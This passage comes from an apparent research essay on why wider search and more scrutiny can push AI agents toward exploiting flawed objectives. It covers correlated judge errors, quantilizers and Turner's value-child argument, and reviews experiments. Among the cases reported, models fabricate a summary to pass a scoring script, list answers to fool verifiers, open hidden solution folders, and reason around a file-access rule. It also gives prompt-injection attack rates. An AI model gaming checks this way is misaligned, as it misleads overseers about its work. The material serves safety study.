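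Language models used as judges share many blind spots. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models from different companies all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also make more similar mistakes. So replacing every judge with a stronger one may let fewer exploits through but make the remaining ones harder for any judge to notice.

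Using a different type of program may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built to make decisions, and found that the two kinds tended to be wrong about the same items. Its explanations include shared training data and conventions missing from the instructions. A manager who knows why the hospital wants shorter waits has information that all of these judges lack.

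### When a check suggests an exploit

Checking a plan closely against the scoring rule can also reveal how to raise its score. Suppose the scheduling program examines why plan B saves 18 minutes and notices that the clock stops when a nurse first speaks to the patient. Noticing this is a legitimate part of checking plan B, but it also provides the idea for plan D. If the program then writes plan D, scrutinizing one option has produced a new one. GPT-5.6-sol did something similar in the SWE-Bench Pro example, when it found the official fix after writing its own.

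Even if checks rarely reveal exploits, they could become a major source of them, because most of a growing budget goes to checks. If one check in 10,000 reveals an exploit, 1,000 checks have about the same 10% chance of producing one as 100 newly generated plans do in the model. The one-in-10,000 rate is only an illustration. The real rate presumably depends on what a check reveals, since an agent can learn more from an explanation of how the check reached its verdict than from a single number.

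Wahi describes a production system in which one program repeatedly revised the instructions of another, and a judge scored the results. After one revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the judge accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the revised program was no more precise at identifying defects. Wahi therefore recommends keeping some evaluation data away from whatever proposes the changes. The same precaution applies to checks on intended value, because an agent that can study them in detail can learn to write plans that pass them.

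### Rare finds and first proposals

Exploits are rare in the model, but some flaws reward outputs that a generator would produce anyway. Wahi compares the two cases using five possible outputs of known quality. In the first case, the evaluator overrates two uncommon, poor outputs and gives its highest score to one that the generator produces once in 200 attempts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several attempts raises average quality from 0.31 with one attempt to 0.68 with eight. With more attempts, the rare output is chosen more often, and average quality falls to 0.29 by 100 attempts. In the second case, the evaluator gives its highest score to a worthless output that the generator produces half the time. Average quality falls to 0.18 with two attempts and 0.05 with four.

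AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score well, appears to have found exploits of the rarer kind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes using it on 67 mathematical problems and observing a "cheating phenomenon". For example, a problem may require a function to be positive everywhere, while the evaluator tests it only at certain points. A long search can find a function that passes at those points but dips below zero between them. Testing other points would expose the fault, but rerunning the same test would only confirm the high score.

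*Vulcan* (2025) describes a search in which a language model wrote fifty rules for managing a computer's cache. The evaluator rated them 3% to 5.1% better than a standard method, but when the researchers read the code, they found the same kind of problem in all fifty. The rules were not independent attempts, since the system showed the model earlier successes, but clearly the flaw could be found without a wide search. Shortcuts were also common in the experiment by Gabor and colleagues, where they made up about a fifth of Claude Sonnet 4's final solutions to the clearly specified problems.

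Whether it is riskier to spend time generating plans or scoring them depends on how common exploits are. If exploits are common, a small pool already contains some, so generating more plans adds little danger. The risk then depends on how clearly the agent can see that the exploits score well. Developers also have a good chance of noticing common exploits, because they appear in ordinary samples. If exploits are rare, the agent will choose one only if it both searches widely and scores accurately. Rare exploits are also much less likely to turn up when the evaluator is tested. Wahi warns that a class of mistakes can be too rare to affect a judge's measured accuracy and still dominate the results once a system optimizes against that judge.

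One objection to the argument from extreme solutions is that real generators propose plans similar to those people have made before. A system trained on hospital rotas, for example, would seldom suggest anything bizarre. The objection has some mathematical support. Choosing the best of n independent candidates makes any particular output at most n times as likely as in a single attempt. If a catastrophic plan appears once in a million attempts, an agent that considers 100 plans will choose it at most once in 10,000 decisions, however highly it scores the plan.

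But one such plan among the candidates is enough for selection to choose it, so an agent that makes a million decisions with 100 candidates each could choose the catastrophic plan about 100 times. The limit also assumes a fixed generator. AlphaEvolve builds new candidates from earlier ones that scored well, and the Llama model in Liu and colleagues' experiment went through hundreds of rounds of training. In both cases, a slightly exploitative candidate that scores well makes a more exploitative one more likely. The objection is therefore convincing when the generator is fixed and the number of candidates is modest, but much weaker when the generator learns from its scores.

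### Whose stakes decide how much to check

The agent decides how much to check based on the stakes under its own objective, which may be very different from the stakes for people. Testing plan D's effect on treatment has no value under the program's objective, even if the delay would endanger lives, because the result can't change the clock reading. In the model, with 100 plans and a hundred checks on each, suppose an exploit is 17 standard deviations worse than an average plan. A perfect test of whether the favorite is an exploit would be worth about 1.8 to the people, more than they gain from all the other checks beyond the first, but nothing to the agent. Even predicting harm may not prevent it. Khattar and colleagues found that their system sometimes correctly predicted that a movement would break a safety rule and chose it anyway, because the expected progress outweighed the penalty.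 They note that this can happen with a perfect simulator. So the people who set the objective have to require the checks they want, or give the agent an objective under which those checks are worth the effort.

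## Whether an agent that examines its own search avoids exploits

An agent can scrutinize its way of finding plans as well as the plans themselves. Before the scheduling program generates 10,000 rotas and picks the one with the highest estimate, it could predict what kind of rota this method usually selects. If the method usually selects a mediocre rota with a misplaced decimal point in its estimate, that is a reason not to use it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that agents with the right kind of motivation will reason like this, and that many fears about extreme plans come from imagining an unwise design.

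### Caring about the grade or about the work

Turner and Baker (2022) criticize two designs in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. In one, an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's only goal is a high score. In the other, the agent considers every possible sequence of actions and takes the one that a fixed utility function rates highest. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so the grader will almost certainly give some of them a very high score by mistake, even if the agent never tampers with it. An agent whose only goal is a high score is searching for those plans.

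A more careful grader may not help. Turner and Baker imagine a group of people who think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan would produce. At least one possible plan would impair their judgment as they studied it and lead them to write down a huge number. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers. If he still wasn't sure he could evaluate a plan safely, he would return an error code without looking at it. Turner answered that any procedure that wasn't perfectly robust would still be hacked.

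In the essay's main example, a mother whose son misbehaves at school can decide what he cares about. She could make him care about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or she could make him care about working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first result evaluation-child and the second value-child.

At first, evaluation-child and value-child act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans that involve him a little too highly. As evaluation-child gets better at predicting her ratings, he works less and spends more time near the gym. Much later, he discovers that if he writes a certain string of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Evaluation-child favors this plan because he wants high ratings, but value-child has no reason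 to choose it because it involves no work.

Value-child also evaluates plans. In a follow-up essay, Turner describes him arriving at school to find his friends discussing a video game. Value-child predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in math class, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He compares two plans and picks the better one, but his goal is to learn math, not to find a plan he would rate highly. If someone offered each child the highest-rated of all possible plans, evaluation-child would carry it out immediately, while value-child would have reason to be suspicious.

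Evaluation-child has a flawed objective because his mother's ratings are only a stand-in for what she wants. Value-child has the objective she intended, so he can go wrong only by misjudging his plans. One reader suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that value-child could make such a mistake, but said that the child would not be searching for it.

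### Judging a method by what it produces

In a comment on the essay, Charles Foster explained why an agent might avoid such mistakes. He pictured a program that lists all possible plans, grades each one by predicting what would happen if it carried that plan out, and returns the highest-graded plan. The program never predicts what would happen if it generated plans by this method. If it did, it would predict that the method will return a plan that exploits flaws in the grader and is probably poor, and it would reject the method as it would reject a bad plan.

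The earlier example, in which one estimate in 1,000 contains an enormous slip, shows how this could work. The top-rated plan is good if the agent chooses from 100 plans, but only average if it chooses from 10,000. An agent that knows about the slips but can't spot them should stop after 100 to 200 plans, even if generating more takes no effort.

This reason to search less comes from the agent's own objective. Turner argues that any agent able to think about its own thinking will have such reasons, whatever it values, because fooling itself would get it less of what it wants. An agent that wants diamonds will therefore look for better ways to make diamonds and avoid thoughts it expects to mislead it.

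### Searching widely without being fooled

A commenter on the follow-up essay described the same problem in human terms. The more plans a person considers, the more likely they are to find an unusually good one, but also to mistake a terrible one for a good one. They can either choose how many plans to consider and where to look, or improve their evaluations so that they can safely search more widely.

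In the example with slips, improving the evaluations is much better than searching less. If the agent takes the median of three independent checks on each plan, slips become so rare that the best number of plans to consider rises to roughly 20,000, and the expected result rises from 2.3 to about 3.8 standard deviations above the average plan. An agent that examines its own search therefore has a reason to search less only until its checks improve.

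Dai doubted that people are good evidence for Turner's view. People consider only a few plans at a time and can reflect on their own thinking, yet they still join cults and adopt crazy ideologies. Turner replied that someone else had designed most of these ideas to win people over. Dai thought many came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and it could come across dangerous ideas just as often. Turner accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought, but held that this didn't affect his criticism of the two designs.

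Dai also worried about competition, since an AI system that maximizes might outperform one that doesn't. Turner thought the maximizer would do worse, because it has to spend computation protecting its evaluations from its own search. That is plausible if the agent can predict where its evaluations fail. If it can't, it won't know which parts of the search to avoid, and its rivals may find good plans there.

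Considering only two or three plans is not enough to make an agent safe either. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the safety of those plans depends on the process that generated them. That process matters more in Turner's own account of human planning, in which most planning happens through habits of thought before any comparison begins.

### What counts as an improvement

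The advice to improve one's evaluations also raises Vivek Hebbar's question, "Improve it with respect to what?" An agent can't find errors in an evaluator by comparing it with itself.

Hebbar suggested that the agent is trying to satisfy an ideal utility function, which its evaluator roughly approximates. The agent then uses the evaluator to rate the plan of searching widely and taking the highest-rated option. A good enough evaluator will predict that this search would find plans it overrates, so it will give the search a low rating. The commenter who had raised the trade-off objected that people don't know their ideal utility function, and that they were improving their judgment long before anyone proposed one. People improve it by noticing regrets, studying other people's mistakes and working through conflicts between their own judgments.

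Another participant offered a simpler standard, comparing how good a plan seems beforehand with how good it turns out to be. For example, someone might be persuaded they'll like coffee, then try it and find it disgusting. The comparison works well for errors in estimates. If the scheduling program estimates that plan B will save 18 minutes and it saves 9, the program learns that its simulation was wrong and can search more cautiously next time. But if plan D is expected to save 40 minutes and does, it passes the test even though patients see a doctor later.

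### When the agent has the wrong objective

Shah asked why the mother should expect to get value-child. She might instead get "almost-value-child," who values doing challenging things that require hard work, so he enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. However carefully he examines his own search, he will conclude that it is working well, because it finds him a harder course each year.

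The earlier model, in which one plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the objective, gives the same result. If the agent has accurate scores, going from 100 plans to 1,000 raises the average score of its choice from 2.65 to 3.73 and its chance of choosing an exploit from about 9% to about 61%. An agent that examines what its search method produces will judge the method by its own objective, so it will want to search more widely.

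Shah argued more generally that calling an agent's values mistaken requires a standard to compare them with, and that an agent that treats its objective as correct by definition has no such standard. He applied this to Bill, a character in one of Turner's examples who wants only to believe that he owns diamonds. Bill might well examine his plans carefully. Before putting electrodes in his brain, for instance, he might study neuroscience to make sure that he would still be the one enjoying the belief. But this scrutiny would not lead him to conclude that he ought to get real diamonds.

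In partial reply to this objection, Turner argued that small differences in values need not lead to disaster. If a father likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't searching for drinks that the father will hate. An agent might also lose part of what makes it value candy, such as salivating at the word, and still pursue it. Shah agreed that values don't have to be perfect, but he worried about a different kind of error. If the people training an agent mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for it, the agent may end up wanting pictures of diamonds. He thought avoiding this would take much the same ability to evaluate plans as building a grader that an agent can't fool.

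The two kinds of error are hard to separate in a system with a planner and a learned value function. *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be...*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers such an agent, whose value function gives high scores both to diamonds and to "Liemonds", fake diamonds that are much easier to make in large quantities. One participant argued that the planner would search for the highest-scoring plan and so find the Liemonds. Training might teach it to avoid the fakes it had already encountered, but it would encounter new kinds after deployment. Another replied that the planner is a tool that the rest of the agent uses, so an agent that wants diamonds will use it to find ways to make diamonds and has no reason to use it to find ways to get the highest score from its own value function.

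Their disagreement was about what the agent is pursuing. If it wants diamonds and uses the value function to recognize them, a Liemond is an estimation error. The agent has reason to learn more about diamonds, and its searches will mostly lead to real ones. If it wants whatever the value function scores highly, a Liemond is a success. The first participant compared this to someone who values saving lives and decides to freeze people's heads for later uploading to a computer. That person wouldn't mind that uploaded people have no genes and so don't count toward evolutionary fitness.

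The argument from reflection therefore works best when the agent has the right objective and understands how its estimates can fail. Even then, a wide enough search may find an error the agent did not foresee, as with value-child and the surgery. When the objective is wrong, the people affected still face the trade-off between excellent and disastrous plans, but the agent has no reason to consider it. For example, a reflective program whose objective is based on clock readings would avoid a rota with a misplaced decimal point but still choose plan D.

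### Limiting selection

Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed another approach in *Quantilizers*, which is to limit how strongly the agent selects for high scores. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution over plans, such as the rotas the hospital's staff might draw up. It ranks those plans by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the trusted distribution.

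This limits the expected harm. If P(x) is the probability of plan x under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer chooses x with probability at most P(x)/q. Multiplying by the harm that x would do, which can't be negative, and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

Suppose one staff rota in 10,000 would lead to a serious accident. A program that picks at random from the top 10% of rotas will choose such a rota at most once in 1,000 decisions on average, and one that picks from the top 1% will do so at most once in 100. This limit doesn't depend on anyone knowing which rotas are dangerous or why they score well, so it holds whether the error is in the estimates or in the objective.

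In the model with rare exploits, using the generator as the trusted distribution and assuming accurate scores, the results are:

| Fraction kept | Chance of choosing an exploit | Average value of an ordinary plan, if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 4.2 |

Quantilization lowers performance. If there were no exploits, the best of 1,000 plans would have a value of 3.2 on average, but an agent that picks from the top 10% gets only 1.8. If the agent keeps a smaller fraction, the ordinary plans it keeps are better, but it is more likely to pick an exploit. At 0.1%, the guarantee gives no useful protection because almost every plan the agent keeps is an exploit. A commenter on Turner and Baker's essay described quantilization as a dial that trades safety against capability, not as a solution to the safety problem.

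The quantilizer can also do better when errors are large enough. In the example with slips, the top-rated of 10,000 plans is only average, but a random choice from the top 1% is worth about 2.4, because only about a tenth of that group have slips.

Neither a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% of plans nor best-of-n with 100 candidates can make a plan more than 100 times as likely as it would be from the generator alone. In best-of-n, this limit rises as the agent generates more candidates. A quantilizer's limit stays at 100 even if it generates a million plans, keeps the top 10,000 and picks one at random, so it can use extra time for generation or scrutiny without weakening the guarantee.

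Repeated decisions weaken this protection. If an accident requires a particular combination of three rotas, and the program picks each rota from the top 10%, that combination can become up to 1,000 times as likely as it would be if staff drew up all three. The program could avoid this by choosing all three together from the top 10% of three-rota plans, but it would then have less freedom to improve each rota.

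A softer method, common in training language models, rewards high scores but subtracts a penalty for departing from the model's original behavior. Another commenter on Turner and Baker's essay worked out that the best policy under this method chooses output x with probability proportional to P(x) × e^U(x), where P(x) is the original probability of x and U(x) is its score in units set by the strength of the penalty. Unlike a quantilizer, this method puts no fixed limit on how much more likely a high-scoring plan can become. If ordinary plans score 0 and one plan in a million is catastrophic but scores 20, the policy will choose a catastrophic plan more than 99% of the time. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% would choose one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

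Both methods depend on the starting distribution. Turner and Baker ask where it should come from, and whether any fraction of it consists mostly of plans people would want. A uniform distribution over all possible plans would be a poor choice because most of its high-scoring plans might be dangerous. Human behavior is safer, but it may contain few plans much better than those people already use, and a quantilizer can't choose a plan the distribution never produces.

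In practice, developers would probably have to train a model to imitate the people they trust. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) found that even a good imitation is unsure what the trusted person would do in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to behavior the person would never choose. When training uses the softer penalty, an agent can then pursue that behavior with little penalty. The same misplaced probability would weaken a quantilizer. If staff would propose a dangerous rota once in a million attempts but the imitation does so once in 1,000, a program that picks from the imitation's top 1% could choose a dangerous rota one time in ten.

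## Experiments on longer reasoning, wider sampling and exploitation

In simple models of choice, extra searching and extra scoring can both make an agent with a flawed objective more likely to choose an exploitative plan. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction on language models by letting them reason for longer, sampling more answers, and changing the checks the answers have to pass.

### Reasoning for longer in eight settings

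*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users don't want. In one, the model works through several tasks at a command line, each described in a text file. One task is to summarize an article, but its file is empty. A scoring program in the same folder checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. The model could leave the task out or report the problem, but in one run Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the scoring program and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

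In another setting, the model gets three tries at a programming problem, with feedback after each try on which tests its program failed. One test has an incorrect expected output, so a correct program fails it. The model can pass every test only by departing from the problem as described, for example by adding a special case for that input.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant up to 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort up to 16,000. All six models exploited the settings more often at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. If effort made no difference and each model were equally likely to exploit more or less often, all six would exploit more often about one time in 64. However, the models faced the same settings, so their results are not independent.

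The effect also varied between settings, and every model had at least one in which more effort led to less exploitation. In one setting, the model played a sales agent who was short of a quarterly quota and could reach it only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. With more effort, the Claude models recorded invalid sales less often, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did so more often.

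Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had considered that reasoning might reduce exploitation by letting models reconsider an impulse to exploit, or increase it by giving them more opportunity to plan. The results for the two Claude models suggest that both happen. Their exploitation rates were highest, or tied for highest, with no reasoning. A little reasoning lowered the rates, and a lot of reasoning raised them again.

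Training had a clearer effect on exploitation than reasoning effort did. The researchers compared four open models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model when its answers pass an automatic check. The trained versions exploited the settings 32% to 170% more often. Averaged over the models, the increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase reflects ability, since a few of the models without this training couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit them.

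Effort can matter much more when the model has to search for an exploit. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the exploit required searching a repository's history for the official fix, and GPT-5.6-sol did this far more often at the highest effort setting than at low effort. In the data-entry setting, by contrast, the scoring program was in plain view.

### A check that accepts lists

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which the shortcut is easy to identify exactly. The model reads descriptions of trains, each marked eastbound or westbound, and has to find the rule that separates them. The rule might be that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. A simple verifier applies the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle and checks the directions. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

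Helff and colleagues ran a second verifier to detect such lists. It renames the trains and cars but changes nothing else. A list then fails because its names no longer match any train, while a rule about red cars still works.

They gave GPT-5-mini 1,000 puzzles at each of three effort settings:

| Effort | Tokens per puzzle | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of unsolved puzzles |
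|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,200 | 55% | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 4,900 | 68% | 32 | 10% |
| High | 13,100 | 80% | 84 | 41% |

More effort therefore produced many more real solutions as well as more shortcuts. Judged by the simple verifier alone, the model's success rate at high effort would have been 88%, not 80%. More effort also left fewer unsolved puzzles on which the model could take a shortcut, which is why the last column matters. When GPT-5-mini failed to find a rule at high effort, it submitted a disguised or open list about two times in five.

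Long reasoning doesn't always have this effect, because a model that can find the rule has less need to list the trains. The larger GPT-5 used 9,400 tokens per puzzle and solved slightly more puzzles than GPT-5-mini at high effort, but it took only 4 shortcuts, compared with 368 for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three.

Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the simple verifier and the other with the renaming verifier. They scored both copies with both verifiers throughout. In the copy trained with the simple verifier, the two scores separated after about 250 steps. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the other copy, the gap stayed near zero.

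Of the experiments, this one most clearly shows the difference between repeating a check and changing what it measures. Both verifiers are exact, so running the simple one a hundred times would give the same result each time. The renaming verifier also runs only once per answer, but it tests whether the answer depends on the trains' names, and a real rule never depends on them.

The renaming check would pass an answer that described each eastbound train in full, car by car, even though such an answer is only a longer list. Nothing suggests that the trained copy found this trick in 500 steps, but a longer or wider search might. The result also comes from a single pair of training runs on one kind of puzzle.

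### Hard tasks and easy exploits

Across all the models that Helff and colleagues tested, 458 shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles and 40 from the easier half, although GPT-5-nano accounted for most of the total.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a similar pattern when they varied the difficulty of three games. For example, they made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses. The models could also look through files where the researchers had hidden the solution and a buggy copy of the game's code. For most of the five models and three games, exploitation rose steadily with difficulty.

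*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), a follow-up study with more realistic tasks, added a folder containing the official solution and tests to each of 89 command-line tasks and recorded every time an agent opened those files. Agents again exploited harder tasks more often, but the researchers measured difficulty by how long the tasks took, so agents may also have had more time to come across the folder. In *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), the official answer wasn't available, yet nearly every coding model tried to recover it on some tasks, mostly the hardest. Some models searched the repository's history and then the whole file system.

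This fits the earlier model of a rare exploit among many plans, in which the agent chooses the exploit only if it outscores the best ordinary plan. The exploit has no advantage on an easy task, where an honest solution passes all the tests, but it may be the only candidate that passes on a hard task.

Exploits are often easy to carry out. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics and programming problems with deliberate loopholes. One version included the correct answer as the problem's ID number, and another used a grader that accepted any negative number. They then cut each chain of reasoning short at several points and made the model answer immediately. Models that had learned to exploit a loophole could usually earn the reward after a small part of their reasoning, while models that had not needed nearly all of theirs.

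GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low effort, even though listing the trains takes almost no reasoning. One explanation is that a model at low effort submits a wrong rule without discovering that it's wrong. At high effort, it tests the rule against the trains, finds that it fails, tries others that also fail, and falls back on a list. Scrutiny would then lead to more exploitation because it correctly eliminates bad candidates. Helff and colleagues also think that larger models use lists as a fallback, but they couldn't read the models' reasoning, so this remains a hypothesis.

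It can't explain every case. In the command-line tasks, half of the agents' first exploits came in the first quarter of a run, probably because the agents found the folder while looking around. But when models played ten games of Wordle in a row, they often played several before they found the hidden solution. Once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

Agents sometimes exploit shortcuts knowingly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks that contained shortcuts and judged that the agents exploited the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs. The agents often submitted results they had recognized as invalid. Instructions that stressed validity lowered the exploitation rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

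More specific instructions worked better in the command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-sol opened the forbidden files on 34.5% of tasks with no warning, on 15.9% with a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, and on none when the warning mentioned solution and test files. Someone can write such a specific warning only if they already know about the exploit, and even then a model may look for a way around the wording. GLM-5.2 was instructed not to read the folder's contents, but reasoned that running the files might still be allowed. It found this loophole, which resembles Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, by examining the rule closely.

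How often a model exploits one kind of flaw is a poor predictor of how often it will exploit another. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. On one, where the tests contradicted the instructions, the models exploited 78% to 100% of tasks. On the other, EvilGenie, they exploited at most 2%. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 exploited the command-line tasks most often and the contradictory tests least often. Results about reasoning effort may vary just as much between kinds of exploit.

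### Taking the best of more samples

Best-of-n increases the amount of generation more directly than an effort setting does. Much of the research on it follows the pattern of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used one reward model as a stand-in for people's real preferences and a second, less accurate one to choose among the answers. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), performance usually rises with n at first and then falls.

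That isn't the only possible result. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways in which true quality can respond as selection gets stronger:

- It keeps rising.
- It rises and then falls.
- It falls and then rises.
- It falls from the start.

In the second case, the turning point is called the hacking threshold. Beyond it, the agent's answers differ more and more from the model's ordinary output without getting better. In the earlier example, where the estimates for plans occasionally contained an enormous error, the threshold was between 100 and 200 plans.

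The candidates with the very highest scores determine which of the four patterns occurs, because best-of-n with a large n chooses among those and ignores the rest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to work out when more samples keep helping and when they lead to reward hacking. On datasets where hacking occurred, the method it derives was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n and generated far fewer answers, which means that much of the extra generation had reduced accuracy.

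An agent can't find its hacking threshold from its own scores, because these keep rising after true quality starts to fall. Someone has to measure true quality on at least a sample of answers. The alternative is to change how the agent selects answers, for example by averaging several reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that averaging reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, as one would expect if the models share some of their errors.

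Khattar and colleagues had their robots choose at random among 75 movements, with higher probabilities for higher scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. A parameter, β, controls how strongly the scores count. When β is zero, every movement is equally likely, and as β grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. They tested four values of β on 60 cases, ten times each. The improvement was modest, and no value was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding violations under every kind of simulator error.

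Tightening the evaluator addresses the cause more directly. Georgiev and colleagues did this when AlphaEvolve exploited loose scoring code in their mathematical searches. This approach works when people can recognize an exploit on sight.

### Trying again until a test passes

An agent that has a pass-or-fail test may keep trying until something passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied this using model-written programs and human-written tests. Some programs passed the tests despite containing subtle bugs, and these made up a larger share of the passing programs as the number of attempts rose.

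This happens because the model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts. Later attempts therefore go to the hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Each attempt is independent of the ones before it, so the model doesn't get worse at programming over repeated attempts.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the share of passing answers that are wrong:

false share = (1 − α) × ε / ρ

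Here α is the chance that an attempt is right, ε is the chance that a wrong answer passes, and ρ is the chance that an attempt passes, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose one wrong program in 100 passes the tests. If half of all attempts at a task are right, about 1% of passing programs are wrong. If only one attempt in 100 is right, about 50% of passing programs are wrong, and if one in 1,000 is right, 91% are.

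Now suppose an agent has 50 tasks of the first kind and 50 of the second, and a wrong program does twice as much harm as a right one does good. On the first attempt, about 3% of the programs that pass are wrong. By the seventh, the model has solved nearly all the easy tasks, and about 35% of newly passing programs are wrong. The agent should stop after six attempts, even with unlimited computation, because each further round does more harm than good on average. In the experiments with real programs, extra attempts likewise soon helped less and then did more harm than good.

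Human experts found the same pattern when they reviewed answers to mathematics problems for *Mining or Synthesis?* The more attempts a problem needed before any answer passed, the more often the passing answers were wrong. Language-model judges underestimated how often passing answers were wrong, so an agent that used one to decide when to stop would tend to go on for too long.

Checking each answer more times may not help either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) treats the number of checks separately from the number of samples, and gives an example in which more checks make the accepted answers worse. In it, 40% of a model's answers are right. Of these, 90% always pass a check and 10% never do. Of the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive and pass any given check 75% of the time. The rest pass only 5% of the time.

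If the agent accepts answers after a single check, 47% of wrong answers get through, and 56.1% of accepted answers are right. If it checks each answer many times and follows the majority, it nearly always accepts persuasive wrong answers, because they pass most of the checks. It rejects the unpersuasive ones, but the share of wrong answers that get through rises to 60%, and only 50% of accepted answers are right.

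The outcome depends on whether persuasive answers pass more than half of the checks. If they passed one check in four instead of three in four, 78% of accepted answers would be right after a single check, and all of them would be right after a long series. So repeated checking amplifies the verifier's tendency to accept or reject each answer, whether or not that tendency is correct. This is a calculation, not an experiment, but it isolates the effect of scrutiny, which none of the comparisons of reasoning effort do.

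### Where longer reasoning helps

Some evidence points the other way. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) gave models choices in which honesty had a downside. Across several model families, models chose the honest option significantly more often when they had to reason before answering, and they generally became more honest the longer they deliberated. Without reasoning, they already chose the honest option about 80% of the time.

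It is not clear that weighing the arguments made the models more honest. Another model, which read the reasoning and tried to predict the final choice, was right about 97% of the time when the choice was honest but only about 53% of the time when it was deceptive, which is little better than guessing. If the written arguments determined the choice, one would expect the second model to predict deceptive choices from them as well.

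Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, compares models with and without thinking when they face prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a file or a web page, and hopes that the agent will follow them. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when Anthropic's additional safeguards were off:

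| Model and setting | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 90.93% | 84.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 3.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, computer use | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Thinking lowered the attacker's success rate in three of the four comparisons, and by a factor of about 20 in one of them. With Anthropic's injection detectors on, thinking lowered it in two of the four. Repeated attempts helped the attacker. Sonnet 5 with thinking resisted about four in five attacks on coding tasks, but across 200 attempts the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

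These results are compatible with the findings about exploitation. Following a stranger's hidden instructions makes an agent fail at its own task, so it has reason to notice them, and more scrutiny should help. It has no such reason to question an easy way to pass its tests unless it also aims to achieve what the tests are meant to check.

Extra computation can also help people find exploits before an agent does. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. It then audited all the computer-use tasks, found that about half either rewarded exploits or made them possible, and removed those tasks from future training. It had missed the problem partly because it had tested the tasks with older, weaker models. Anthropic has since found that weaker models can find more of the exploits that stronger models later discover if they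 are given much more computation and suitable prompts and tools. A wide search for high-scoring plans therefore helps the people who set the objective if they run it before the agent does and read the results.

### Varying generation and scrutiny separately

None of the effort comparisons separates the different uses of extra reasoning. With 16,000 tokens instead of 2,480, a model can think of more approaches, test each one more carefully, and spend longer studying the scoring program. We can't tell from the final exploitation rate which of these made the difference, so we also can't tell whether an agent that spent its extra time only on scrutiny would exploit more or less.

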